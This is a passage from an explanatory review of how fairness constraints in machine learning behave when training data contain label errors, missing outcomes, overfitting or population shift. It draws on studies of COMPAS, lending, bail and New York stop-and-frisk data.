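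Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity, but their counterexample involves people missing from the data. If half of each group would repay, and half of B's good borrowers are missing, a perfect classifier violates parity because it approves 50% of the sample from A but only a third of that from B. Wrong labels alone do not cause this problem, since changing a label does not change who is in the data. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2024) derived a condition under which demographic parity also recovers the best classifier. With label errors alone, this condition reduces to the inequality for equal opportunity. It is harder to trust when people are missing, because it conflicts with Blum and Stangl's counterexample unless the developer can measure parity on the full population.

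### How far the result extends

Sharma and Deshpande also proved that the main theorem's two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, so in Blum and Stangl's setting equal opportunity recovers the best classifier exactly when both hold. They then relaxed some of the assumptions, letting the best classifier's error rate vary from person to person as long as it stays below some limit under one half. They still assumed that the true rates of the outcome are equal across groups.

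Real populations include many borderline cases, in which either outcome is about equally likely. To handle these, Sharma and Deshpande consider a classifier that can decline to decide but incurs a penalty when it does. If the best classifier of this kind satisfies equal opportunity on the cases it decides, then constrained training on the biased data reproduces those decisions under the same two conditions. This guarantee does not cover the borderline cases, so it is most informative when there are few of them.

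A further theorem covers developers who can only use a restricted family of models, such as linear ones. It requires that the best model in the family satisfy equal opportunity on the true data and remain the best after distortions of the outcome probabilities up to a small size ε. If nobody is missing from the data, the condition becomes rν ≤ ε, where r is the disadvantaged group's share of the population and ν is the share of its favourable cases that are wrongly labelled. With ε = 0.05 and a disadvantaged group that makes up a fifth of the population, the constraint can cope with wrong labels for up to 25% of that group's favourable cases, well below what the original theorem allows. For data that pass through several biased stages, the paper derives limits on how many stages the constraint can undo. It also warns that such simple models of bias cannot fully represent historical discrimination.

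These theorems fit crime data poorly. The favourable outcome is not offending, so the error that equal opportunity can repair is innocent members of group B being recorded as offenders. Police records contain some errors of this kind, but far more offences are missing from them than are wrongly included. In the worked example, 150 of A's 200 offenders appear innocent, which breaks the assumption that A's data are correct. Blum and Stangl argue that their equal-rates assumption can be realistic, citing crimes for which groups have similar offence rates but very different arrest rates. Drug possession is one such crime, but most drug offences are never recorded, so the main error is that offenders are labelled innocent, the opposite of the error equal opportunity can repair.

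The label errors are also unlikely to be random. If false arrests cluster in heavily patrolled neighbourhoods, a model can learn to predict them from a person's address. The innocent people without a record are then not a random sample of all innocent people in the group, and the model can avoid flagging them while it flags those who were falsely arrested.

### What constraints did to COMPAS data

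The theorems suggest that a constraint might improve accuracy on true outcomes even when accuracy measured against the records falls. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2025) argues that this is true of COMPAS, the risk score at the centre of the ProPublica dispute. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai first trained an ordinary logistic regression on 60,789 COMPAS records from Broward County and measured whether its predictions were more unequal than the data.

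Their measure is the disparate impact ratio, where 1 means equal treatment and lower values mean more bias. They report 0.48 for the data and 0.37 for the model's predictions. They define the ratio as the rate of "positive" outcomes for Black people divided by the rate for everyone else, and state that "positive" means high risk. But COMPAS rated Black people high risk more often, so that calculation would give a number above 1. The reported values fit only the inverse, the high-risk rate for everyone else divided by the rate for Black people. A footnote confirms this by reporting that Black people were 2.07 times as likely to have a high-risk rating in the data and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions.

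The simple model therefore exaggerated the inequality in its training data. One likely reason is that a classifier outputs whichever label is more probable. If 45% of one group and 55% of another are rated high-risk, a model with no other information about them will flag nobody in the first group and everybody in the second. However, the labels in this test were COMPAS's own ratings, divided into low and high risk, so the result does not directly measure what the model would do with biased arrests.

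Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then imposed fairness constraints and compared the constrained models with the most accurate unconstrained ones:

| Constraint | Accuracy for Black people | Accuracy for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 76.0% to 52.5% | 81.9% to 78.2% |
| Equalised odds | 73.8% to 69.2% | 80.4% to 81.7% |

In relative terms, demographic parity reduced accuracy by 30.9% for Black people and 4.5% for everyone else. Equalised odds reduced it by 6.1% for Black people and raised it by 1.6% for everyone else.

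Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that these losses don't really harm society. Courts mainly want to predict violent crime, not arrest. If arrests exaggerate the risk that Black people pose, a model that agrees less with the arrest data could be more accurate about crime. Their reasoning is sound to the extent that accuracy on biased labels can't measure how much a fairness constraint harms society, but it can't show that the harm is zero.

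The demographic parity model achieved parity by flagging almost nobody as high risk. The unconstrained model flagged 218 of 621 Black people and 82 of 623 others, while the constrained model flagged 14 and 9. In a follow-up dataset that recorded rearrests within two years, the constrained model missed 250 of the 262 Black people whom police rearrested and 171 of the 179 others. Those misses would be harmless only if nearly all of the arrests were mistaken or irrelevant to the court's decision.

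The equalised odds model is a better case for their argument. Its accuracy at predicting rearrest barely changed, going from 74.6% to 74.2% for Black people and from 78.5% to 77.5% for everyone else. The share of people it flagged despite no rearrest fell from 27% to 8% for Black people and from 10% to 3% for others. But among people police rearrested, it still flagged 49% of Black people and 28% of others, so the model did not satisfy equalised odds even on these recorded labels.

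Whether either constraint improved predictions of crime depends on how the arrest data are wrong. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, and they cite research in which police arrest Black suspects more readily. Fogliato and colleagues saw the opposite pattern in the violent incidents they studied. Where arrests understate offending, a constraint that lowers the predicted risk will increase the error. Even where arrests overstate offending, the constraint helps only if the correction is about the right size, which can't be determined from the training data.

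Mortgage lending raises the same difficulty. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe an earlier study, co-written by Khern-am-nuai, in which researchers trained a model on American mortgage applications from 2019. A fairness constraint reduced the gap in approval rates between Black applicants and everyone else from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points. Approvals rose from 4,722 to 12,494 for Black applicants and by about 6% for others. Accuracy fell by about 15 points for Black applicants and 2 points for others.

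Accuracy in that study means agreement with the lenders' past decisions. If lenders had turned away Black applicants who would have repaid, a model that corrected this discrimination by approving them would disagree with the lenders, and its measured accuracy for Black applicants would fall. Its measured accuracy would also fall if it approved rejected applicants who could not afford the loan. Repayment data could distinguish these two cases, but only for applicants whom a lender had approved.

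### Reweighting the records

A developer can give some records more weight in training instead of constraining the model. Suppose half of each group would repay a loan, but the records show repayment for only a quarter of group B. Counting each of B's recorded repayments three times gives B the same balance of repayments and defaults as group A. Blum and Stangl prove that this kind of reweighting recovers the best classifier when label errors are the only problem.

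Reweighting can fail if some people are missing from the data and others are mislabeled. Suppose a quarter of each group would repay. Group B begins with 200 people who would repay and 600 who would default, but only 200 of those 600 remain in the data. Half of the people who would repay are then wrongly recorded as defaulters. The records show 100 repayments among 400 people, which matches the true rate of a quarter, so reweighting changes nothing and the wrong labels remain.

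Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, developed a more general method. They imagine someone who tries to label each case accurately but has a bias against some groups. The true labels satisfy a chosen fairness rule. The recorded labels have some amount of bias, and among all labels with that amount they are the closest possible to the truth. Jiang and Nachum measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Under these assumptions the two sets of labels are related as follows:

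true probability of label y ∝ recorded probability of label y × exp(Σ λₖcₖ(x, y))

Here x is a person's features, each cₖ expresses one fairness rule for one group, and each λₖ is a number that reflects how biased the records are. The developer never has to change a label, because training on the recorded labels with suitable weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, although it also changes how much influence different kinds of people have on the model.

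The developer finds the weights by trial and error. For demographic parity, the developer starts with equal weights for all records and trains a model. If the model gives the favourable prediction to a group less often than to the population as a whole, the developer raises that group's λ, which increases the weight on the group's favourable records and reduces the weight on its unfavourable ones. The developer then retrains the model and repeats the cycle. With one group and λ = 1.1, for example, favourable records have a weight of 0.75 and unfavourable ones 0.25, a ratio of three to one.

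Under demographic parity, the assumption about closeness means that bias divides the odds of a favourable label by the same factor for everyone in the group. If that factor is three, a person with a 90% chance of repaying has a 75% chance of a favourable label, and a person with a 50% chance of repaying has a 25% chance. Crime records are unlikely to fit this pattern, since members of the same group can face very different levels of policing depending on where they live.

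The choice of fairness rule matters even more. A developer who chooses demographic parity has to assume that the groups truly have equal rates of the outcome, and the procedure adjusts the weights until the predicted rates are equal. If the true rates differ, it removes a real difference as though it were bias. Equal opportunity and equalised odds do not require equal rates, but their formulas contain the true labels, so Jiang and Nachum use an approximation that depends only on a person's group and recorded label.

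They tested the reweighting method on COMPAS and four other standard datasets. On COMPAS, it reduced the measured violation of demographic parity from 0.205 to 0.016 but raised the error rate from 31.5% to 35.4%. A more conventional constraint left a violation of 0.050 and an error rate of 40.2%. On a dataset used to predict which American communities had high crime rates, the method almost eliminated the violation but raised the error rate from 11.6% to 30.1%. These error rates are measured against the recorded labels, so they cannot show whether the method recovered the true ones.

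In another test, Jiang and Nachum created the label errors themselves, so they could check predictions against the correct labels. They changed the labels of a random 20% of training images of handwritten digits to "2". The constraint required the model to predict "2" for 10% of images, the true rate. An unconstrained model was 88.2% accurate, a conventional constraint reached 94.1%, and reweighting reached 96.2%, close to the 97.9% of a model trained on correct labels. These gains depended on knowing how common "2" really was. A police department doesn't have the equivalent figure for crime, although victim surveys can provide rough estimates for some offences.

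Another approach is to specify the errors directly. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) lets a developer write down the probability of each recorded label given the true outcome and the person's group. Those probabilities have to come from expert knowledge or from a small sample with both biased and unbiased labels. In hiring, a second panel could conceivably provide such a sample by reassessing some applications. For crime, it would require finding out who had committed offences that the police never recorded.

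### Which rules hold under which errors

A developer may only want to know whether the chosen fairness rule will hold on the true outcomes, even if the model isn't the most accurate one. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, studied this for a firm that sets a score threshold for each group and accepts everyone above it. They considered label errors that hurt the disadvantaged group and label errors that favour the advantaged one.

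Suppose the records wrongly mark a random subset of the qualified members of the disadvantaged group as unqualified. Equal opportunity compares only qualified people, and those still recorded as qualified are representative of all who are, so the rule still holds on the true outcomes. Equalised odds fails because it also compares unqualified people, and that category now includes qualified ones. If the records instead mark some unqualified members of the advantaged group as qualified, equal opportunity generally fails too, because the people it compares are no longer all qualified. Label errors do not affect demographic parity, so it holds in both cases.

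A firm that satisfies demographic parity or equal opportunity can still do harm when its records understate the disadvantaged group's qualifications. It raises the threshold for both groups, so it rejects more people than it would with correct data. Liao and Naghizadeh illustrated this with credit scores for Black and white Americans. They treated the original repayment rates as true, lowered those of Black borrowers in the training data and applied the resulting thresholds to the original data. Without a constraint, even fairly low bias led the lender to exclude Black applicants entirely, which every constraint they tested prevented. The thresholds rose less under equal opportunity than under demographic parity.

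On two other standard datasets, covering income and German credit, constrained models were sometimes more accurate on the true labels than unconstrained ones. The fairness results mostly matched the theory. The exception was equal opportunity in the German data, which still held when the researchers mislabelled unqualified members of the advantaged group. The data contained few such people, and the model already accepted most qualified applicants in both groups.

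Errors in the features are a separate problem, and they affect demographic parity too. If a test understates the scores of qualified people in one group, the firm sets its thresholds using the wrong scores. In Liao and Naghizadeh's simulation of this case, neither demographic parity nor equal opportunity held on the true data.

The table below applies their results to crime prediction, where innocence is the favourable outcome. "Holds" means that a model that satisfies the rule on the records also satisfies it on the true outcomes. In the top two rows, errors are assumed to be random among people in the same group with the same true outcome. Offences that police miss, as in the middle row, are probably the more common error in practice. Demographic parity holds in every row, but the case with 400 offenders showed that a model can flag the same share of each group and still treat offenders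 unequally.

| Label error | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records show innocent members of the disadvantaged group as offenders | Holds | Holds, and recovers the best classifier under Blum and Stangl's conditions | Fails |
| Records show offenders in the advantaged group as innocent | Holds | Generally fails | Generally fails |
| Both errors occur, and police also miss some offenders in the disadvantaged group, as in the worked example | Holds | Fails | Fails |

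## What happens when the records leave people out

Fairness constraints can also fail when every recorded label is correct, because censored data have no label for some people. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only after approving the loan, and police learn whether a person is carrying a weapon only after a search. Blum and Stangl's theorem covers missing people only if they are missing at random among those with the same group and outcome. Lenders and police officers instead select people by credit history, address or appearance, and a model may use the same information to make its predictions.

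### A worked example

Suppose a lender scores applicants from 1 to 10, and a higher score means a better chance of repaying. Groups A and B each contain 100 people who would repay, with ten at each score. In the past, the lender approved members of A who scored at least 3 but required members of B to score at least 7. The repayment records therefore cover 80 of these people from A and 40 from B, all correctly labelled.

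A developer builds a model that approves everyone who scores 5 or more. It would approve 60 of the 100 good borrowers in each group, so it satisfies equal opportunity. But in the records, it approves 60 of A's 80 good borrowers, or 75%, and all 40 of B's, so it appears to favour group B.

To satisfy equal opportunity on the records, the developer could raise B's threshold to 8. The model would then approve 30 of B's 40 recorded good borrowers, which is also 75%. But the constraint would make a previously fair model unfair, because the model would now approve 60% of all good borrowers in A and only 30% in B.

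### Where the remaining unfairness comes from

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, worked out when this happens. They distinguish the training population, whose outcomes are in the records, from the target population, on which the model will be used. Their measure, inequity of opportunity, is the share of good borrowers in A whom the model approves minus the same share in B. A positive number means the model is unfair to B. Residual unfairness is the inequity left in the target population after the developer has reduced it to zero in the training population.

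The developer removes the inequity by setting a separate threshold for each group, so that the model wrongly rejects the same share of good borrowers in both groups' records. For each group, let Δ be the change in that error rate between the two populations:

Δ = share of good borrowers rejected in the records − share rejected in the target population

Kallus and Zhou prove that:

residual unfairness = Δ(A) − Δ(B)

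The proof starts from the fact that the gap in approvals in the target population equals B's error rate there minus A's. Both groups have the same error rate in the records, so that rate cancels when we subtract Δ(B) from Δ(A), leaving the same gap. In the example, A's error rate rises from 25% in the records to 40% in the target population, so Δ(A) is −15 percentage points. B's rises from 25% to 70%, so Δ(B) is −45 points. The difference is 30 points, which equals the gap between approval rates of 60% and 30%.

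Censoring can make a model much less accurate for both groups without making it unfair, as long as both groups' error rates shift by the same amount. If selection depends only on group membership, neither rate shifts. A lender that had approved a random half of group A and a random tenth of group B would have few records for B, but they would be representative, so a constraint that held on them would also hold for all applicants. This fits Ceccon and colleagues' finding that removing members of a disadvantaged group did relatively little harm by itself. Kallus and Zhou think such cases are rare, because selection usually works through proxies such as neighbourhood.

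### Disparate benefit of the doubt

In the example, the lender lent to members of A with scores as low as 3 but not to members of B with scores of 6. Kallus and Zhou call this "disparate benefit of the doubt". As a result, the records include only the strongest applicants from B, so a threshold based on those records is too strict for everyone else in B.

The constrained model harms the same group again under either a strong or a weak condition. The strong condition requires that, at every threshold, A's good borrowers score lower in the records than in the target population, while B's score higher. Δ(A) is then never negative and Δ(B) never positive, so no model that satisfies equal opportunity on the records can be unfair to A. If the differences are strict at every threshold, every such model is unfair to B unless it approves everyone or no one.

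That condition will rarely hold, because a lender that wants its money back will favour high scores in both groups. The weak condition allows both groups' records to be skewed in the same direction, as long as the skew is worse for B. More precisely, there must be a range of thresholds in which Δ(A) is greater than Δ(B) for any choice of threshold for each group. Every constrained model with both thresholds in that range is unfair to B. The worked example meets this condition.

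Kallus and Zhou simulated 100,000 loan applicants whose chance of repaying depended on their number of bank accounts and missed payments. Any model that approved the same share of good borrowers in each group, as counted in the records, was unfair to the disadvantaged group in the full population. This was true for any share from 58% to 95%.

The group treated unfairly depends on how the earlier decision-maker selected people. In a test on real credit card data, Kallus and Zhou compared cardholders above and below the median age of about 32. When they removed the people with the lowest incomes from the training data, models constrained to be fair on the remaining data were unfair to younger cardholders over a range of thresholds. When they instead removed the people with the lowest income per dependant, the models were unfair to older cardholders.

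Similar results apply to people with the unfavourable outcome. If police have scrutinised armed people in one group less closely than in another, a model can miss equal shares of the recorded weapon carriers in each group but unequal shares of all carriers. Equalised odds requires equal false positive and false negative rates across groups, so either form of selection can break it.

### Reweighting to the target population

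A developer can sometimes correct for missing people by letting those in the records stand in for them. Each record gets a weight:

weight = chance that a similar person is in the target population ÷ chance that a similar person is in the records

Here "similar" means having the same group and the same recorded features. If the lender in the example had also approved a random tenth of B's applicants with scores from 1 to 6, the records would include six of the 60 good borrowers with those scores, each with a weight of ten. The weighted records would represent all 100 good borrowers in B, and the developer would see that a threshold of 8 approves only 30% of them. Kallus and Zhou prove that weighting recovers the true error rates under certain assumptions, so the developer can impose the fairness constraint on the weighted rates.

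A lender that keeps its rejected applications can estimate the weights by modelling which applicants it approved. Police have no file on the people they did not stop, so a developer needs separate data on the population, such as a census. *Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling* (2022) also trains models on biased data and outside information, and penalizes them for exceeding a chosen level of unfairness.

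### Stop-and-frisk in New York

Kallus and Zhou used reweighting to study New York's stop, question and frisk programme, which let police stop people on reasonable suspicion and sometimes search them. Officers stopped around 600,000 people in 2011 and found no evidence of a crime in about 90% of stops. Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression on stops for suspected weapon possession to predict whether a search would find a weapon. The inputs included the police precinct, the person's sex, the location of the stop and 30 indicators of the officer's reasons for suspicion. They then supposed that police would use the model to choose whom to stop and search, and they set a threshold for each race to satisfy either equal opportunity or equalised odds on the stop records.

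To estimate what the model would do across the city, they weighted the stops so that the mix of races and precincts matched census survey data. The paper treats innocence as the "positive" label, so its false negatives are innocent people whom the model flags, and its false positives are weapon carriers whom it misses. In the stop records, the equal opportunity model flagged 11% of innocent people in every group. The equalised odds model flagged 14% of innocent people and missed 20% of weapon carriers in every group. The estimates for the city were:

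| Group | Equal opportunity: innocent people flagged | Equal opportunity: carriers missed | Equalised odds: innocent people flagged | Equalised odds: carriers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 20% | 15% | 22% |
| Black | 14% | 13% | 17% | 15% |
| Black Hispanic | 15% | 22% | 19% | 15% |
| White Hispanic | 20% | 11% | 22% | 12% |
| Other | 16% | 12% | 17% | 18% |

Under the equal opportunity constraint, the model would flag innocent white Hispanic residents nearly twice as often as innocent white residents. Equalised odds increased the share of innocent people flagged in every group. It narrowed the gap between these two groups from nine percentage points to seven, but only because the rate rose more for white residents.

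The weights depend only on race and precinct, so these changes come entirely from differences between where police stopped members of each group and where members of that group live. The model must have flagged innocent white Hispanic people more often in precincts where police had stopped relatively few of them. This may be because officers in heavily policed precincts searched many people on weak grounds and found few weapons, so the model learned to rate people there as lower risk.

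The results show that error rates that are equal in the stop records may not be equal in a population with a different geography. The results are less reliable as estimates of what would happen to ordinary New Yorkers, because Kallus and Zhou assumed that, within each race and precinct, the remaining inputs had the same distribution in the city as in the stops. Those inputs include reasons for suspicion, which officers recorded only for people they had decided to stop, and most residents would give an officer no such reason. The weighted data are therefore a more representative sample of stops, not of the city's residents. The method would also miss any tendency to stop Black or Hispanic people on weaker grounds than white people in the same precinct.

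### When reweighting fails

Reweighting assumes, among other things, that selection into the records is unrelated to outcome among people with the same group and recorded features. Statisticians call such data missing at random. Kallus and Zhou consider this reasonable in their examples, because a lender or police officer doesn't know the outcome in advance. But the decision-maker may know something relevant that is not in the data. A judge sees how a defendant behaves in court, and an officer sees a bulge under a jacket. If judges use such clues well, the defendants they release will be safer than detained defendants with identical files, and no weighting of the files can correct for this. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that many earlier methods assumed this problem did not exist.

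The other assumption, overlap, is that everyone in the target population had some chance of entering the records. In the original loan example, no member of B with a score below 7 ever got a loan, so there are no records of such people to give extra weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that overlap is rarely a reasonable assumption for this kind of data, because the people whom experts find easiest to reject never have a recorded outcome.

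As Chen, Li and Mao (2023) explain in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, one response is to assume a bad outcome for anyone whom several decision-makers would consistently reject. This seems sensible if their agreement reflects expertise, but if they share a prejudice, the assumed labels will reflect it.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, researchers can learn about some of the missing outcomes. A strict judge may detain someone whom a lenient judge would have released, but random assignment gives both judges similar defendants, even in ways nobody recorded. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) used this in *The Selective Labels Problem* to compare algorithms with judges, with a method they call contraction.

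Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, while a strict judge releases 80 of 100, and 16 of those 80 fail to return to court. To test an algorithm, a researcher takes the 90 defendants the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known, and removes the ten the algorithm rates as riskiest. If only 12 of the remaining 80 failed to return, the algorithm would have done better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The comparison works best if the algorithm would also have detained the ten people the lenient judge detained, since their outcomes are unknown. The comparison can't test an algorithm that releases more people than the most lenient judge, and because it uses overall failure rates, it doesn't show whether the algorithm treats groups equally.

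Chen and colleagues use the same variation to train a model. In a simple example, two judges each see 100 defendants, all with identical files. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 21 commit misconduct, and the strict judge releases 70, of whom 15 do. The 20 additional releases led to six more cases of misconduct, a rate of 30%. If those 20 people are also typical of all 100 in their risk of misconduct, 30% is the rate that would occur if judges released everyone with that file. Chen and colleagues consider the conditions for an exact answer too strong for many cases.

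Without that condition, the data still limit the possible answers. The lenient judge released 90 of 100 defendants, and 21 of them committed misconduct. We don't know what the ten detained defendants would have done if released, so the true rate for all 100 must lie between 21% and 31%. Chen and colleagues derive the tightest such limits for each kind of case and train a classifier to perform as well as possible under the least favourable values within those limits. A developer who wanted to check equal opportunity would need similar limits for each group, and if those limits were far apart, the same model could be either fair or very unfair.

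### A case where censoring did little harm

*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) applied this approach to racial fairness, using data on New York City defendants arraigned between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 72% of them before trial, and 30% of those released missed a court date or were rearrested. To estimate this share for all defendants, the researchers compared judges with different release rates and extended the pattern to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. Some judges released 85% or more, so the extrapolation was fairly short.

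A conventional risk model, trained only on released defendants, gave Black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Correcting for the missing outcomes of detained defendants reduced the model's squared error by about 12.5% but barely changed the racial gap. Most of the gap came from the inputs. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have a previous felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and a conviction raised the model's risk score.

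Arnold and colleagues removed the gap by subtracting from each input the average racial difference among people with the same misconduct potential. The adjusted model was still more accurate than the conventional one, with 12.1% lower squared error. They then repeated the adjustment using only released defendants, without accounting for the people missing from the data. This left a small, statistically insignificant racial gap.

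Kallus and Zhou found the opposite in the stop-and-frisk data. The most likely reason is that far fewer people were missing from the New York bail data. Judges released 76% of white defendants and 69% of Black defendants, so the released group resembled all defendants much more closely than people stopped by police resemble a city's residents. The tests also differ, because Arnold and colleagues mainly measured average scores, while Kallus and Zhou measured errors at particular thresholds. Rearrest is part of the outcome in the bail study, so unequal policing could still affect the labels.

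### What a developer can establish without the missing outcomes

A lender can measure demographic parity without knowing outcomes, so it can check all its applicants, including those it rejected. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, use this to compare algorithms without assuming anything about why outcomes are missing. They ask whether some alternative would be more accurate for both groups than an existing algorithm without widening the demographic parity gap.

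One test of an existing algorithm fills in each missing outcome with the algorithm's own prediction. This assumes that the algorithm is right about every person whose outcome is unknown, which is the best possible case for it. If an alternative still makes fewer errors in both groups, it would do so whatever the missing outcomes were. The test requires data that contain both outcomes for every kind of person, so it can't help with people whom the lender always rejected. Passing the test also proves little, since an algorithm might pass only under the assumption that it was never wrong about the people with missing outcomes.

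Equal opportunity is harder to check because it depends on the missing outcomes. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that a lender who measures it only among people its current policy accepts will always find a gap of zero, because the acceptance rate in that sample is 100% for both groups.

Predicting whether rejected applicants would have repaid can fill the gap in a lender's records, but it can also introduce bias. Suppose the predictions understate repayment by ten percentage points for rejected applicants in both groups. If the lender rejects 60% of B and 20% of A, it will underestimate the overall repayment rate by six points in B and two in A, making B look four points worse relative to A. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the true gap between groups in repayment rates or accuracy stays within a chosen limit if the gap calculated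 from the predictions and the distortion the predictions introduce are each no more than half that limit. Because nobody has seen the outcomes of rejected applicants, they estimate the distortion by reweighting accepted applicants, which again assumes that the recorded features explain selection.

The most reliable solution is to collect some of the missing outcomes. If a lender approved a small random sample of the people it would normally reject, their repayments would show how many good borrowers it had been turning away in each group. The lender would lose money on some of those loans. The police equivalent would be to search randomly chosen people without grounds for suspicion.

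## Why a constraint met on past records can fail on new ones

A developer checks a fairness constraint on a limited sample of people from one period, then uses the model on other people later. Even if every label is right and nobody is missing from the records, the constraint can fail on these new people. The model may overfit the sample, or the population may change after the developer collects the data.

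### Fitting the sample too closely

Suppose a model flags 20% of innocent people in group b, but the developer's data contain only 70 of them. By chance, the share flagged in the data could easily be nine percentage points too high or too low, so the measured gap may be zero when the real gap is that large. With 700 innocent people, the margin shrinks to about three points. Training makes the problem worse because it searches for a model whose gap is small on these particular records.

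Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, derive an upper limit on how much larger the gap can be on new data from the same population. The limit rises with how strongly the trained model depends on individual records, and with how far changing one record could move the measured gap. For demographic parity, one record can move the gap by at most:

1 / (n₀ + 2) + 1 / (n₁ + 2)

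Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two groups, and the 2s prevent division by zero. This comes to 0.4 percentage points with 500 people in each group, and 1.1 points with 900 in one and 100 in the other. Equalised odds also divides each group by outcome, so the equivalent figure is 2 / (m + 2), where m is the size of the smallest of the four subgroups. If only 20 members of the smaller group reoffended, a single record could move the measured violation by up to nine points. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for demographic parity, which carries over to the population only if the model has not fitted the sample too closely and neither group is too small.

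When Laakom and colleagues trained neural networks on COMPAS data, the demographic parity gap was larger on test data than on training data for every method they tried, especially when there were few training examples. Some fairness penalties made the difference between the test and training gaps twice as large as it was with ordinary training. Networks learn from small batches of records, and drawing half of each batch from each group helped reduce the gap on test data. With 2,500 training examples, this cut one method's test gap between men and women from 0.098 to 0.008, but another's fell only from 0.136 to 0.126.

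### Networks that memorise their training data

A large enough network can learn to predict every label in its training data correctly. It then satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds on that data, as any perfect predictor does, so a penalty on differences in error rates between groups has nothing left to reduce. Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, call this an "illusion of fairness". A demographic parity penalty does not have this problem, because perfect predictions can still select different shares of each group.

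Veldanda and colleagues tested MinDiff, an equal opportunity penalty in the TensorFlow machine-learning software, on networks that had to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 6% of the blond people in the data were men, so the networks failed to recognise blond men far more often than blond women. In a small network, the penalty cut the gap between these failure rates from 49 to 37 percentage points. In the largest network, the gap fell only from 42.5 to 41.6 points.

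Keeping the large network from memorising its data made the penalty useful again. The researchers either stopped training early or kept the loss from falling below a set level. They then adjusted the decision thresholds so that the gap between men and women was at most ten points. At that gap, the largest network made errors on 6.1% of test images with the penalty alone and 4.7% when either method was added.

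In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021), Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues found a similar problem in networks that diagnose conditions from chest X-rays. They scored how well the networks ranked patients with a condition above patients without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average difference between the scores for men and women was 0.002 on the training images and 0.047 on the test images. With an equalised odds penalty, the training difference was still 0.002, but the test difference rose to 0.087.

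The test set had only 234 images, so the increase may be due to chance. On about 45,000 other images held back from training, the difference was 0.007 both with and without the penalty. There is therefore much better evidence that the penalty failed to help than that it did harm. Applying the penalties to held-out data didn't solve the problem either, which the researchers attribute partly to overfitting on that data.

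For face recognition, they changed the training rule so that the network would separate women's faces more sharply. On new photographs of people in the training set, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.3 to 1.4 percentage points, but on photographs of 1,000 people outside the training set, it rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points.

However, *Equal Improvability* (2022) reports no such overfitting in a large network trained on German credit data under a different fairness rule. That network misclassified about 13% of its training examples, so it had not memorised them. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) proposes applying the fairness constraint only to a network's final layer, which leaves far fewer parameters free to fit the sample.

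### When the population changes

More data from the same period will not help if the population changes. Whether a fairness rule still holds depends on what changes. Suppose a model flags 70% of people who reoffend and 20% of people who do not, in both groups, and 30% of each group reoffends. The model flags 35% of each group, so it satisfies equalised odds and demographic parity. If the reoffending rate in group b rises to 50%, the same model will flag 45% of that group. Equalised odds still holds, but demographic parity does not. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that some fairness rules carry over exactly, as equalised odds does here, while others drift.

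The result assumes that, within each group, the model's inputs for people with a given outcome are distributed as they were before. A change in policing can break this assumption. When New York police began making many more marijuana arrests, the mix of people with an arrest on record changed, so a model's error rates for them could change too.

Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, studied a simpler change, in which only the relative sizes of the groups differ between the training data and the target population. They begin with a rule that requires equal average loss in each group. Let R₁ be the unconstrained model's loss for the majority, R₀ its higher loss for the minority, and R the constrained model's loss for both. The constraint makes overall performance worse when:

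majority's share of the target population > (R₀ − R) / (R₀ − R₁)

Suppose the unconstrained model makes errors on 10% of the majority and 30% of the minority, while the constrained model makes errors on 18% of each. The constraint adds 8 percentage points of error for the majority and removes 12 for the minority, so it lowers the overall error only if the majority makes up less than 12/20, or 60%, of the target population. If the majority makes up 90%, the constraint raises the overall error from 12% to 18%. If each group makes up half, the constraint lowers it from 20% to 18%.

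Maity and colleagues also prove when a constraint recovers the best model for the target population. That model must satisfy the fairness rule. Under the equal-loss rule, the constraint can then correct any error in the groups' shares. Under a version of equalised odds, the training data may contain far too few members of one group at each outcome, but the overall rate of each outcome must be about right.

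They tested this on COMPAS data, with an equalised odds constraint across four groups defined by race and sex. On test data resampled to make the groups equal in size, the constrained model was 65.2% accurate and the unconstrained one 63.4%. On test data with the original mix, the unconstrained model was slightly more accurate, at 66.8% against 66.0%. The resampling changed the group sizes but kept the rate of rearrest the same, which is the kind of change the theorem covers.

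Real changes in police data are rarely so simple. The theorem assumes that a model's average loss within each group (or, for equalised odds, within each group and outcome) is the same in the training data as in the target population. Maity and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing these fairness constraints is pointless if that assumption fails. It generally fails when labels are wrong or police have stopped an unrepresentative part of a group.

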